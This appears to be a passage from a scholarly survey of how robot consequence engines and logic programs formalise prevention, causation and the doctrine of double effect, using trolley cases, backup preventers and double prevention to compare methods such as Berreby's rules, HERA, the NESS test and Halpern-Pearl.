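If every movement leaves the human equally safe, the robot picks one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the one least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead right and bumps into the human, who then does not fall. This movement prevents the fall whichever of the other three we compare it with. The engine can choose it by ranking the four outcomes, without deriving a statement about prevention.

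Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with small wheeled robots called e-pucks in a 220 by 180 cm arena. The hole was a 60 cm square that existed only in software. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H stood in for the human and could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole. A could therefore save H by driving into its path and making it turn away. Every half second, the engine simulated about 30 possible movements, each 10 seconds into the future.

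When A was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A intercepted it in every run, though the paper does not report how many runs this trial had. H was never tested alone, so the claim that it would otherwise have reached the hole rests on its program and starting direction.

The third trial added another robot, H2, heading for the hole from the same distance as H. In 33 runs, A saved at least one robot in about 19 (58%), both in about 3 (9%), and neither in about 14. In one of those 14, A tried to reach both robots and got to neither in time. A succeeded when small differences in timing or position made the engine detect danger to one robot first. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they thought such a rule needed an ethical justification, not an engineering one.

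The simulator modeled H as continuing in a straight line at its current speed. This was not quite accurate, but the engine started each simulation from H's latest position, so the errors shrank as A got closer.

#### What one step of lookahead misses

Thirty-three runs cannot establish what a robot will do in every situation. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine to use a model checker, a tool that examines every possible run of a program. They used a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. At each step, each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole, and the robot could move to any square.

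They proved that if the engine selects an action after which it predicts that a human will fall, it also predicts a fall after every other action the robot could take at that moment.

This guarantee did not protect both humans in the grid. One never fell, but the second fell with a probability of 0.71875. Before either human was in danger, the robot always moved to a far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. The hole then lay between the robot and the second human, and the robot could not get past. A different first move might have prevented the fall, but by the time that human was in danger, no available action would have. The engine simulates only one robot action at a time, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot identify an action that will leave it with only bad options later.

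#### Later versions and descendants

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the engine to small humanoid NAO robots. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that this version evaluates only a sample of possible movements, whereas the e-puck version evaluated a whole grid. The robot infers where the "human" is going from the direction of the human's gaze. It then considers at most five destinations: two fixed locations in the arena and three points along the human's expected path. It discards any point it could not reach before the human.

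In one experiment, the "human" walked towards a dangerous location and the robot stepped into its path, going closer to the danger than the human did. In another, the robot did the same despite the human's order to go elsewhere, which it carried out afterwards. The short list of options makes the robot faster, but if the only position from which it could stop the human is not on the list, the engine will treat the harm as unavoidable.

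In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues keep the ethical reasoning in a separate layer of the controller so that people can inspect and verify it. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) uses the simulator for storytelling. One robot simulates an action without performing it and describes it aloud. A second robot with the same kind of simulator can then simulate the story itself.

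A more recent descendant addresses the problem of the far corner. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, name the consequence engine as one of their closest antecedents but object that it judges single actions or short plans. They add up violations of norms over a whole trajectory, including violations that arise from the interaction of several agents. At each step, their filter replaces the planned action *u*₀ with the action *u* that minimizes

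‖*u* − *u*₀‖² + *η*Ψ(*u*),

where Ψ measures how badly an action violates the norms and *η* is the weight given to violations. The first term keeps the correction small. This formula looks only at the current step, but a version with a longer horizon could in principle count a human's later fall against the move to the corner. It would still have to predict that fall correctly.

Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, cite the verified engine but do not use simulation. Their rules use the facts of a case to determine a level of risk, then use that level to determine a decision. The rules can recommend a protective action, but they do not compute what would have happened without it.

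### Which alternative should the program use?

"If the agent had not thrown the switch" does not specify what the agent does instead. This hardly matters when there are only two options, but it does matter in the scene that Berreby and colleagues used in 2015, where the same agent can throw the switch or push the man off the bridge. An agent who does not throw the switch could do nothing, in which case the five die, or push the man, in which case they live.

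There are at least four ways to choose the comparison, and they produce different results. The last column shows the result of each for an agent who does nothing, which leaves the man safely on the bridge.

| An act prevents a harm if the harm would have occurred... | Does throwing the switch prevent the five deaths? | Does doing nothing prevent the man's death? |
|---|---|---|
| if the agent had done nothing | Yes | No |
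| under at least one alternative | Yes | Yes |
| under every alternative | No | No |
| if the agent had done what they would otherwise have done | It depends on the agent | It depends on the agent |

A definition of prevention that requires only one alternative to be harmful is too broad, because anyone who walks across a bridge without pushing people off it would be preventing deaths. Requiring every alternative to be harmful is too strict, because a rescuer with two good ways of saving someone would prevent nothing by using either. This stricter requirement is close to cruciality, which is useful for assessing responsibility but is a poor definition of prevention.

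Comparing an action with doing nothing gives the most natural answers here, and Lindner and colleagues and Berreby and colleagues make this comparison when they remove an action. But doing nothing is not always an option, and the rules of the 2015 scene exclude it. If a program compares only the throw and the push, the five live in both cases, so neither act counts as preventing their deaths. To get the expected answer, the program has to use a run that the model forbids.

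It can also be unclear what counts as doing nothing. For a driver halfway round a bend, it could mean holding the wheel still or letting go of it, and the car would end up in a different place in each case.

The remaining possibility is to compare the action with what the agent would otherwise have done. Suppose the agent was about to push the man, noticed the switch and threw it instead. Compared with the push, throwing the switch saved the man, killed the person on the side track and made no difference to the five. This comparison is often practical for a robot because its controller has already proposed an action. Batzorig and colleagues measure their corrections from that proposed action. For a person, the program would need a model of the person's intentions.

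#### What does everyone else do?

The program must also specify how other people would act in the run that did not happen. In the earlier example, a friend hides Sam from Pat, who would otherwise have shot him. If the friend does not hide Sam, Pat has a chance to shoot him that did not exist in the original run. When Berreby and colleagues reverse a single choice, nobody takes new opportunities, so Pat does not shoot him. Comparing the two runs would therefore imply that hiding Sam made no difference to whether he lived.

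In the format of Lindner and colleagues, a modeller could write the shooting as a scheduled event that happens if Pat can find Sam. Removing the friend's action then leads to Sam's death, so the friend prevented the death. The two programs would give different results for the same story because Pat is assumed not to shoot in one and to shoot in the other. The full tree of simulations contains both possibilities but does not indicate which is more likely.

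Berreby and colleagues make this assumption because they regard an agent's new choice as an outside addition to the story, and a program that added such choices freely could make almost any outcome depend on almost any act. But the assumption does not suit threats from other people, where the point of a protective act is often to stop someone from taking an opportunity.

A program can make these assumptions visible by reporting prevention as a comparison between two complete runs. Lindner and colleagues use "prevents" informally in much this way, for an alternative plan that avoids a harm in the original one. The program would report that throwing the switch prevented five deaths compared with doing nothing, but none of those deaths compared with pushing the man. The moral principle would then have to specify which comparison counts. This would keep the causal model neutral, whereas fixing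 the comparison in advance may already settle part of the moral question.

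## Backup preventers and the prevention of a rescue

Throwing the switch counts as saving the five workmen under most of the definitions so far. These definitions differ on cases where something else would have stopped the train anyway, and on acts that remove a safeguard, such as cutting a rope someone has thrown to a drowning swimmer.

### A second fielder and a wall

A fielder catches a ball flying towards a window. A second fielder behind him would have caught it if he had missed. Most people say that the first fielder prevented the ball from breaking the window. If a brick wall stands there instead of the second fielder, most people say that he did not, because the window was never in danger. But the window would have survived without his catch in both cases.

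The philosopher Michael McDermott, who introduced the wall case in 1995, noticed that people tended to change their answer when he asked whether the catch or the wall had kept the ball from the window. Since the ball never reached the wall, they chose the catch. John Collins, who added the second fielder in 2000, suggested that the cases feel different because we can easily imagine a fielder dropping a ball, while a ball passing through a brick wall is far-fetched.

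If the backup fails with probability *q*, the catch lowers the risk to the window from *q* to zero. For a decent fielder *q* might be 0.1, and for a wall it is close to zero. But the wall is just as reliable after McDermott's question as before it, so *q* can't explain why people change their minds. They seem to use "prevent" both for making a difference to the outcome and for actually doing the stopping. Usually the same act does both, but when there is a reliable backup, a catch can stop the ball and make little or no difference to the outcome.

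In the 2018 program of Berreby and colleagues, the rules that examine a single run give the first fielder credit whether the backup is a second fielder or a wall. The test of counterfactual validity gives different results for the two cases. It reverses one choice and assumes that nobody takes any option this opens up. Without the first catch, the ball reaches the second fielder, who could now catch it. The test assumes that he doesn't, so the window breaks and the first catch passes. A wall stops the ball automatically, without making a choice, so the window survives and the first catch fails the test.

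These results match most people's first answers, but the program reaches them for a poor reason. It treats the second fielder as if he had stepped aside, however good he is. A safety net that often tears would count as a perfect backup, because automatic events in the model never fail at random. Berreby and colleagues knew that backups needed more work and left to future research the cases in which one cause stands in for another.

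Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, require the modeller to state what would have happened in situations that never arose. The modeller does this with a *policy*, a function that assigns a set of events to every state of the world at every time, including states that the actual run never reached. The simplest way to write a policy is to list what each person attempts at each moment. An attempt succeeds only if its preconditions hold, so the modeller can write that the second fielder tries to catch the ball when it would reach him. He then works like the wall, and with either as the backup, the outcome is the same with or without the first catch.

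### A barrier on the main track

Now suppose that a solid barrier stands on section 2 of the main track, between the switch and the workmen. A train that hits it stops without hurting anyone. There are four possible runs:

| | Barrier on main 2 | No barrier |
|---|---|---|
| The agent throws the switch | One person dies on the side track | One person dies on the side track |
| The agent does nothing | Nobody dies | Five people die |

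With the barrier in place, the but-for test implies that throwing the switch did not save the five, because they would have lived anyway. It also implies that the barrier did not save them, because once the agent has thrown the switch, they live with or without the barrier. Yet if we take away both, the five die. The definition reconstructed from the work of Lindner and colleagues has the same problem, because it can remove several of the agent's actions together but cannot remove the barrier, which is not an action.

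The 2015 rules of Berreby and colleagues give the opposite result. To model the barrier, we add an automatic event in which the train hits it and stops, and give this event priority over the train moving on. Throwing the switch still counts as preventing the crash, because the new event changes none of the steps that led to that result before.

Like the missing rails discussed earlier, the barrier is a counterexample to Berreby and colleagues' claim that a prevented harm depends on the absence of its preventer. But it is a harder case because the program's answer has some merit. The train never reached the barrier, and the switch kept it off main 4, just as the first fielder's catch kept the ball from the window. If the agent does nothing, the same rules credit the barrier, which is then what actually intervenes.

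Berreby and colleagues want this result for causation, as in the case of Suzy and the bottle. Treating prevention the same way would be consistent, but they would then have to give up the claim about dependence.

For judging whether an act is permissible, I think dependence matters more, and the difference between the fielder and the switch shows why.

Thanking the first fielder for a redundant catch is harmless because the catch hurt nobody, but throwing the switch kills someone. A program that weighs prevented harms would count five lives in favour of throwing it, even though this saves nobody. The 2018 program at least contains the information needed to avoid this mistake. In that program, throwing the switch counts as preventing the crash but fails the test of counterfactual validity, because the barrier would stop the train automatically. A moral principle could require an act both to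 count as prevention and to pass this test before anyone counts as saved.

A program needs to represent an unreliable barrier with a probability rather than a yes or no. If a barrier protecting five people fails one time in ten, doing nothing leads to half a death on average, while throwing the switch kills one person for certain.

### The NESS test

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A cause only has to be necessary for the sufficiency of its own set, so the outcome need not depend on it if another sufficient set was also present.

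The main example in the program by Sarmiento and colleagues is the polluted lake mentioned earlier. One of the two factories makes internet-connected speakers and the other makes life-saving medicines. The medicine factory's wastewater is harmful only because the treatment plant that normally cleans it has broken down.

If both factories start production together, the run goes as follows:

| Time | What happens | What becomes true |
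|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both factories start production | There is wastewater from both |
| 1 | The wastewater enters the lake | Pollution is too high |
| 2 | The village's water plant fails | The village has no water |

The program works backwards from the village's loss of water. The last event to bring this about was the failure of the water plant. That event was automatic, so the program searches for its trigger and finds the pollution, which came from the discharge. The discharge had two possible triggers, and both were present. One was speaker wastewater, and the other was medicine wastewater together with a broken treatment plant. Speaker production is necessary for the first trigger, and medicine production and the broken treatment plant are each necessary for the second, so all three count as causes. The search stops at people's actions and the facts that held at the start.

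In the other version, the speaker factory starts a few hours earlier, so the lake is already too polluted to treat when the medicine wastewater arrives. The program treats an event as a cause only of changes the event actually made. The medicine wastewater changed nothing that mattered to the village, so only speaker production counts as a cause of the harm. Sarmiento and colleagues prove that their program finds all the causes that fit their definition and no others.

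#### Does the test cover prevention?

The program finds the causes of events that happened and facts that held, including negative facts such as "the treatment plant is not working". Prevention might therefore seem to need no separate method, because a program could look for what caused the five workmen to be "not dead" at the end of Switch.

The definition is unhelpful here because it treats the cause of a simple fact as the last event that made it true, and the five were alive from the beginning. The program would therefore trace their survival to the starting state and not to the throwing of the switch, whether or not there was a barrier.

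Sarmiento and colleagues say they intend to add a "prevent" relation in future work, and they call it indispensable to ethical reasoning. In their sketch, if an event does not occur because someone has made true a condition that had to be false for it to occur, whatever caused that condition also caused the event not to occur. This covers a passer-by who pulls a pedestrian off a crossing, but not yet Switch, where throwing the lever directly stops only the train's first move along the main track. The program would still have to work out that the later moves, and finally the crash, would have followed from that first move.

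The 2025 paper classifies cases in which more than one cause could have produced an outcome. It defines a causal path as a series of events, each of which helps to trigger the next, ending in an event that occurred. But one of its examples is close to a backup preventer. A collapsed bridge blocks a river and stops a boat, and a second collapsed bridge blocks the river further on. Sarmiento and colleagues treat this as *trumping*, in which the second cause also runs to completion but the outcome has already occurred. The outcome here is that the boat stops. If we instead describe the outcome as the boat never reaching the port, the first bridge is a preventer and the second is its backup.

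Describing the outcome positively is useful when a preventer stops something. It helps less in Switch, where a program could easily establish that the agent caused the train to be on the side track but would still need a reason to connect this with five people standing somewhere else.

### Holding the backup still

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl keep the idea behind the but-for test but let the modeller hold some other facts fixed. In Halpern's later version of the definition, the fixed facts must keep their actual values. An act is then a cause if changing it changes the outcome while those facts stay the same.

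For the barrier case, let *S* be 1 if the agent throws the switch, *H* be 1 if the barrier halts the train, and *D* be 1 if the five die. With the barrier in place,

*H* = 1 − *S*

*D* = (1 − *S*) × (1 − *H*).

The agent throws the switch, so *S* = 1, *H* = 0 and *D* = 0. If we change only *S* to 0, the barrier halts the train (*H* = 1) and *D* stays at 0, so *D* does not depend on *S* under the but-for test. If we instead hold *H* at its actual value of 0 and change *S* to 0, *D* becomes 1. Throwing the switch is therefore a cause of the five's survival, despite the barrier.

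The objection is to the scenario we just imagined, in which a train reaches an intact barrier and does not stop. Bourgne (2023), in *Éthique et causalité*, calls this kind of step a "miracle" that is hard to justify. Halpern has admitted the difficulty. When both children throw at the bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first, his definition requires Billy's rock to miss even when Suzy's is out of the way. Sarmiento and colleagues quote him as saying of this step, "I am sort of violating the way the world works." They add that different versions of the definition let the modeller hold different facts fixed, which they think brings a policy choice into what should be a factual inquiry.

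How serious this is depends on the backup. The two fielders have the same equations as the switch and the barrier, with the first catch in place of *S* and the second in place of *H*. Holding the second catch at 0 means imagining that the second fielder drops the ball, which sometimes happens. If a wall replaces the second fielder, it means imagining that the ball goes through the bricks. Under the definition, the first fielder gets credit in both cases, although only the wall case requires imagining something physically impossible. Collins gives a very similar explanation of why people judge the two cases differently.

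The result also depends on including *H*. Suppose the modeller records only whether the barrier is there (*B* = 1) and writes *D* = (1 − *S*) × (1 − *B*). Throwing the switch is then no longer a cause on its own, because the model has no variable for the halting of the train that could be held at 0. Under Halpern's later version, the throw and the presence of the barrier together form a single cause, because the five die only if both are changed.

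### Preventing a preventer

In a case by the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy is flying a bomber towards a target and Billy is escorting her in a fighter. An enemy pilot takes off to shoot Suzy down. Billy shoots him down first, without Suzy knowing, and she bombs the target. This is *double prevention*, because Billy prevented an attack that would otherwise have prevented the bombing.

Hall uses the case to argue that "cause" covers two relations. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but nothing travels from the dogfight to the target, so the shot did not produce the bombing. *Causing is Achieving* (2023) has a separate relation for such cases. It distinguishes conditions that must be true for an event to occur from conditions that must be false, and defines an act as *allowing* the event if it prevents a condition that must be false.

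In *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, Skow (2023) argues that only some double prevention is causation. He distinguishes *interrupting* a preventer, which means stopping it when it is already preventing something, from *blocking* it, which means intervening before it has started. He counts interrupting as causation but not blocking. The enemy pilot had not yet begun to stop Suzy, so on Skow's view Billy blocked him and did not cause the bombing.

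Two rescues show how this affects moral reasoning programs. In one, someone cuts the rope holding a climber who has slipped, and the climber falls. In the other, a rescuer throws a rope to an exhausted swimmer, but someone cuts it before it arrives, and the swimmer drowns.

| Method | Cutting the climber's rope | Cutting the swimmer's rope |
|---|---|---|
| Berreby and colleagues' single-run rules | Causes the fall | Prevents the rescue, but has no link to the drowning |
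| NESS program | Causes the fall | Does not cause the drowning |
| But-for test | Causes the fall | Causes the drowning |
| Halpern and Pearl | Causes the fall | Causes the drowning |

The first two rows depend on how a program represents the rope. The climber falls if the climber is off the ledge and no rope is holding. Cutting the rope makes the second condition true, so the program treats the cut like any other cause. The swimmer drowns because the swimmer is in the water and exhausted, and the cut changes neither condition. Adding "no rope in the swimmer's hands" as a condition would not make the NESS program count the cut as a cause, because that condition was already true before anyone threw the rope.

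These programs therefore make nearly the same distinction as Skow, although their designers did not intend this. But the distinction is a bad guide to permissibility. Someone who cuts the rope while it is still in the air does not seem to act any better than someone who waits a second until the swimmer is holding it. If a principle forbids only causing death, a program could forbid the later cut and permit the earlier one.

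One of the double-effect rules that Berreby and colleagues printed in 2015 seems to describe the swimmer's case, but it can never apply. It forbids an act that prevents a desirable event if that event prevents an undesirable one. Here the act is the cut, the desirable event is the rescue and the undesirable event is the drowning. The rule can't apply because a rescue that has been prevented doesn't happen, so it can't prevent the drowning.

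Berreby and colleagues count the prevention of a desirable event as a bad effect, so their program counts the cut against the agent as the loss of a rescue, though not as a death. The philosopher Matthew Hanser has argued that preventing someone from being saved is distinct from both killing and letting die. A programmer who agrees with him could keep the program's classification and add a rule against preventing rescues. One who regards the cut as killing would instead need to connect it with the drowning, using either a second run of the program or a rule that follows the causal chain through the rescue that did not happen.

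Comparing runs with and without the rope being cut easily connects the cutting to the drowning, provided the rescue would have gone ahead. But if the rescuer has to choose to pull the swimmer in, the 2018 assumption that nobody takes new options again hides the connection. Under that assumption, the rescuer never pulls, so the swimmer drowns whether or not anyone cuts the rope.

#### A safeguard that would not have helped

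Backups and double prevention can occur together. The 2025 paper by Sarmiento and colleagues includes a well-known puzzle in which one assassin poisons a desert traveller's canteen and a second assassin empties it before the traveller can drink. The traveller dies of thirst. Emptying a canteen normally removes water that would have kept its owner alive, but this water would have killed him. Under the but-for test, neither assassin caused the death, because the traveller would have died of poison without the second assassin and would still have died of thirst without the first. Under the NESS test, emptying the canteen counts as a cause if the model includes a rule that a traveller without water dies of thirst. The poisoning does not count as a cause, because nobody drank the poison.

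The lake example has a similar structure. Suppose a saboteur broke the medicine factory's treatment plant. When both factories start together, the broken plant belongs to one of the sufficient sets, so the saboteur is a cause of the village's loss. When the speaker factory starts first, the medicine wastewater makes no difference, so the saboteur is not a cause, although the sabotage is the same in both versions. A program that judged people only by what they caused would not blame the saboteur in the second version.

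### Whose safeguard was it?

Sometimes it matters who provided the safeguard. Philippa Foot distinguished starting a harmful sequence from allowing one to run its course, and she counted removing an obstacle as a way of allowing. Jeff McMahan has argued that removing an obstacle can be either killing or letting die. In one of his cases, someone jumps from a burning building and a firefighter places a net below. The jumper's enemy drags the net away, and the jumper dies. McMahan regards this as killing. In another case, the firefighter moves the net himself to catch two other jumpers. On McMahan's view, he lets the first jumper die but does not kill him.

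The physical facts can be the same in both cases, in that a net moves and a person hits the ground. For McMahan, it matters whether the person who removed the aid had provided it, whether it was already working, and whether it could continue without more effort from that person. None of the four methods in the table takes account of who provided the aid. Moving the net has the same effects whoever does it, so under the rules, the enemy and the firefighter have the same causal relation to the death. The structural equations are also identical unless the modeller adds something to distinguish them.

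A program that records events has most of the information needed to identify when an agent withdraws their own aid. The 2018 model of Berreby and colleagues attaches an agent's name to every action, and the NESS program can find the event that last made a fluent true. A programmer could therefore add a rule that counts an agent as withdrawing their own aid if they end a fluent that their earlier action made true. The firefighter would satisfy this rule, but the enemy would not. The rule depends on who provided the aid rather than who legally owns it, so a firefighter who borrows a neighbour's net has still provided the aid.

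Aid that needs continuing effort is harder to represent. A rope tied to a tree can be an ordinary fluent, which stays true until something ends it. A rope that someone must keep holding looks like a non-inertial fluent, which lapses unless someone renews it. But in the 2018 code, non-inertial fluents persist through any moment when someone omits an action. If the rescuer stops holding the rope, the program keeps the rope in place for one more step. By the time the rope drops, the program no longer connects the drop with the rescuer's omission, so nobody counts as having caused the climber to fall. The modeller can avoid this by treating letting go as an action, but then the program cannot distinguish ceasing to help from actively removing help.

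The rule about withdrawing aid also works only if the run starts early enough to include the withdrawal. In the pollution example, the treatment plant is already broken at time 0, so the program attributes the damage to the starting state. It cannot distinguish a case where the medicine company neglected its own plant from one where someone else wrecked it.

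## Is the harm itself what prevents the greater harm?

In Switch, the agent's act keeps the train away from the five. In Footbridge, the train is kept away from them only by hitting the man, so the rescue depends on the collision that kills him. The push therefore fails the condition on means in the doctrine of double effect.

To apply this condition, a program needs a test for whether a harm is a means. Researchers have proposed several, and nearly all distinguish the two trolley cases correctly. The tests differ in how much the modeller must decide beforehand, and they give different results on cases that differ only slightly from those two.

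### From a label to a question

In *The Potential of Logic Programming as a Computational Tool to Model Morality*, Saptawijaya and Pereira describe their early programs, which generated each possible decision, discarded those that broke the double-effect rule, and ranked the rest by their consequences. In the rule for pushing the man, the hand-written label "intentional killing" applies when a human is on the track, that human stops the train, and someone dies.

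Berreby and colleagues object that none of these conditions concerns intention, so a programmer could just as easily have given them the opposite label. This is slightly unfair, because "that human stops the train" is the fact that distinguishes Footbridge from Switch. But the program only retrieves the label that the programmer attached to this fact, and never uses the fact to work out how the five survived.

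In *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* (2017), Pereira and Saptawijaya replaced the label with a counterfactual query based on Judea Pearl's account of counterfactuals. The program infers background conditions that would explain the observed facts, keeps those conditions fixed, changes one fact, and works out what follows. To test whether a harm was a means, the program removes the harm. If the five would have died had the man on the bridge survived, his death was a means. In Switch, the five would have lived even if the person on the side track had survived, so that death was a side effect.

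The modeller no longer has to write "intentional" into the model but still has to decide what cancelling a death involves. If the program cancels only the death and leaves the man's body in front of the train, the train still stops, so the query classifies his death as a side effect. The query gives the expected answer only if the model treats being hit and dying as a single event. Most of the other tests have the same weakness.

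### Four rules, two of which never apply

The 2015 program of Berreby and colleagues uses the record of events to work out which events caused or prevented others, then checks for harm used as a means. An event is undesirable if it takes away a right, such as the right to life, and desirable if it establishes one. A good effect is either causing something desirable or preventing something undesirable, and a bad effect is either causing something undesirable or preventing something desirable. Combining the two kinds of bad effect with the two kinds of good effect gives four rules, and an act is impermissible if any of them applies.

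| Rule | The act... | ...and that event... |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | causes an undesirable event | causes a desirable event |
| 2 | causes an undesirable event | prevents an undesirable event |
| 3 | prevents a desirable event | prevents an undesirable event |
| 4 | prevents a desirable event | causes a desirable event |

Rule 2 forbids the push in Footbridge because the push causes the crash into the man, and that crash prevents the crash into the five. In Switch, throwing the switch also causes a fatal crash, but this crash prevents nothing. It only removes the train from the end of the side track, from which it could never have reached the five. Rule 1 plays no part in either case, because the model contains no event of saving the five, who simply stay alive.

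Rule 1 can also apply where it shouldn't, because this program counts every event as a consequence of itself to keep other rules short. If a modeller writes an emergency amputation as one event that takes away bodily integrity and restores health, that event is both undesirable and desirable. It also counts as a means to itself, so the program forbids the operation.

Rule 3, which could not apply to the cutting of the swimmer's rope, can never apply to anything, and neither can rule 4. Both rules involve an act A, a middle event E1 and a final event E2, and both require `Prevents(A, E1)`, which holds only if E1 never occurs in the run.

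- Rule 3 also requires `Prevents(E1, E2)`. The first condition in the definition of `Prevents` is that the preventer occurs, so E1 must occur.
- Rule 4 also requires `Consequence(E1, E2)`. An event can have a consequence in three ways: it has an effect, it is a consequence of itself, or it has a consequence that in turn has another. The first two require the event to occur. The third begins with a shorter chain from the same event, so it always comes down to one of the first two. Again, E1 must occur.

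Both rules therefore need an event that happens and doesn't happen.

Asking what E1 would have done if it had occurred would not be enough to fix the rules, because they also pair the wrong kinds of event. With that change, rule 3 would apply to cutting the swimmer's rope, even though the cut has two bad results and no good one that they could be a means to. The loss of a desirable event E1 can be a means to something good only if E1 would have caused an undesirable event or prevented a desirable one, which is the reverse of what the printed rules require.

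The gap matters in a variation on Footbridge. A man is already lying on the track between the train and the five, and an automatic hoist is about to lift him clear. The agent switches the hoist off. The train hits the man and stops, and the five live. Like the agent who pushes, this agent ensures that a man's body is there to stop the train. But the program treats switching off the hoist as preventing a desirable event, the lift, and not as causing the crash, because the act did not put the man on the track. Rules 1 and 2 do not apply, and the two rules about preventing desirable events never apply, so no means rule forbids the act.

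#### What the 2017 framework changes

The 2017 framework of Berreby and colleagues does not fix the idle rules. It has no relation for prevention, so only rule 1 remains. Rule 1 is enough for the medical example, because the model records the 30 deaths under treatment Gamma as producing 30 favourable outcomes, which trigger 30 cures. The deaths therefore count as means to the cures.

It is not enough for Footbridge, because the rule that forbade the push was rule 2. If someone wrote the trolley cases in this framework, the program would still reject the push, but only because it would count one death and no lives saved. It would reject throwing the switch for the same reason.

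The modeller could add an event called "the five are saved", triggered when the train stops. The crash into the man would then lead to this event, and rule 1 would forbid the push. But the crash on the side track also stops the train, so the program would conclude that the death there also saved the five.

The framework has a second test, based on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. The modeller lists the aims of each action. An action is impermissible if it leads to an event that involves people and is not among those aims. This rule forbids all three medical treatments, and it would forbid both trolley acts, since the death is not an aim in either. In effect, it forbids actions with side effects on people, whether or not anyone made use of those people. Perversely, an agent who threw the switch in order to kill the person on the side track could satisfy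 the rule by listing that death as an aim.

### Deleting the harm from the plan

Lindner and colleagues test whether a harm is a means to a goal by changing the plan. A harmful fact is a means if the plan achieves the goal, but deleting the harmful effect from some selection of the plan's actions makes the goal fail.

In the Footbridge model, the only effect of pushing the man is that he is dead on the track. If we delete that effect, he stays on the bridge, the tram runs on and the five die, so his death is a means of saving them. In Switch, if we delete the one man's death, the tram still takes the side track and the five still live, so his death is not a means of saving them.

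The words "some selection" are there because of two examples. In the first, someone switches on an electric light and also lights a candle to see an object in a dark room. Illuminating the room is clearly a means to seeing the object. But if we delete this effect from the electric light alone, the candle still illuminates the room, and if we delete it from the candle alone, the electric light still does. The object becomes invisible only if we delete the effect from both.

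Deleting the effect from every action that has it can give the wrong answer, as the second example shows. Each press of a toggle switch makes the light change state and the button spring back. If someone presses it twice and we delete both presses, the light ends in the same state as before, so pressing would appear irrelevant, but if we delete only one, it ends in the other state. The test therefore has to allow for deleting an effect from one action, from several or from all.

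This makes the test broad. If a light is off at the start and the switch is pressed twice, the light ends up off, and pressing the switch counts as a means to that result. The test is also slow. If 20 actions in a plan have the same harmful effect, there are over a million selections to try. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking a plan for harmful means is co-NP-complete, and no known method for problems of this kind is fast in the worst case.

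They also describe a plan in which the harmful means makes no difference to how much harm occurs. The agent's action makes two facts true, one neutral and one harmful. A later event achieves the goal if the two facts are both true or both false beforehand, and it makes the harmful fact true in any case. Deleting the harm from the action leaves only the neutral fact true, so the goal fails and the harm counts as a means. But if the agent had done nothing, the event would still have achieved the goal and caused the same harm. The test's result depends on a version of the action without the harm, which the agent had no way to perform.

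A more practical difficulty is that the definition, as worded, deletes effects only from the agent's own actions. In the Switch model, the tram's movement, a scheduled event, kills the one man. His death is therefore not an effect of anything in the plan, and the test has nothing to delete. The test gives the right answer, but it would give the same answer even if his death were what prevented the greater harm.

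The test works in Footbridge because, in the model, the man's death is a direct effect of the push and happens before the tram arrives. If the push only put him on the track and the tram then killed him, as in the model of Berreby and colleagues, there would again be nothing to delete, and his death would not count as a means. A programmer could extend the test to the effects of events, but would then have to decide whether killing the man and stopping the tram are one effect or two.

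### HERA and the route written into an equation

HERA is a software library for robots that make or explain moral judgements. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe each situation with a *causal agency model*. The modeller supplies:

- the actions open to the agent, of which the agent performs exactly one;
- the possible consequences, with a structural equation for each;
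- a number for how good or bad each action and consequence is;
- a set of intentions for each action.

No chain of equations may lead back to its starting point. The intentions for an action must include the action itself, and the action must influence every consequence the agent intends.

HERA uses the but-for test to identify means. The program sets a bad consequence to false, leaves the action in place, and recalculates. If a good consequence disappears, the bad one was a means to it.

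For Switch, let *A* be 1 if the agent acts, *O* be 1 if the one person dies, and *F* be 1 if the five die. The published equations amount to

*O* = *A*

*F* = 1 − *A*.

With *A* = 1, setting *O* to 0 leaves *F* at 0. The five live whether or not the one person dies, so the death is not a means of saving them.

The HERA paper doesn't model Footbridge, but a natural version would be

*O* = *A*

*F* = 1 − *O*.

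Setting *O* to 0 now makes *F* equal to 1. The five die if the man does not, so his death is a means.

The two models differ by a single letter. Unless someone intervenes on *O*, it always equals *A*, so both models predict the same deaths for each choice. The modeller has to know how the five survive and write this into the second equation. That is not so different from attaching a label, but the equation makes a causal claim that people can check without any moral opinion, just by asking whether the five would survive if the side track were empty.

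Lindner and colleagues model a robot that looks after an elderly man, Mr. Smith. To get him to exercise, it falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. He believes the lie, which motivates him to exercise, and he becomes healthy. Without the false belief he would not be healthy, so HERA counts the belief as a means to his health and forbids the lie. Only the means condition rules out the lie. The condition against bad intentions does not, because the false belief is not among the robot's listed intentions.

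Another case gives a less comfortable result. A boat is about to sink under the weight of four people. If the crew throw the biggest person overboard, he dies and the other three live. If they do nothing, all four drown. HERA permits throwing him overboard. Lindner and colleagues explain that this does not cause his death under the but-for test, because he would have drowned anyway.

The act would be allowed under the equations even without this explanation. In them, the survival of the three depends on whether the boat sinks, which depends on whether the crew throw the man out. The three would survive even if he did not die, as long as he was off the boat. The same reasoning would allow the push in Footbridge if the model represented the pushed man's presence on the track as what stopped the train, and his death as only a result of being there.

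### Removing the person

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses a richer logic called the *deontic cognitive event calculus*, which adds operators to the event calculus for what agents know, believe, intend and ought to do. Its double-effect rule has separate clauses for intention and means. The agent must intend at least one good effect and no bad ones, and no bad effect may be a means to a good one.

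To decide whether a harm is a means, the program removes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in it, then checks whether the good effect still follows. (The printed formula appears to keep exactly the statements it should remove, but the accompanying explanation is clear.)

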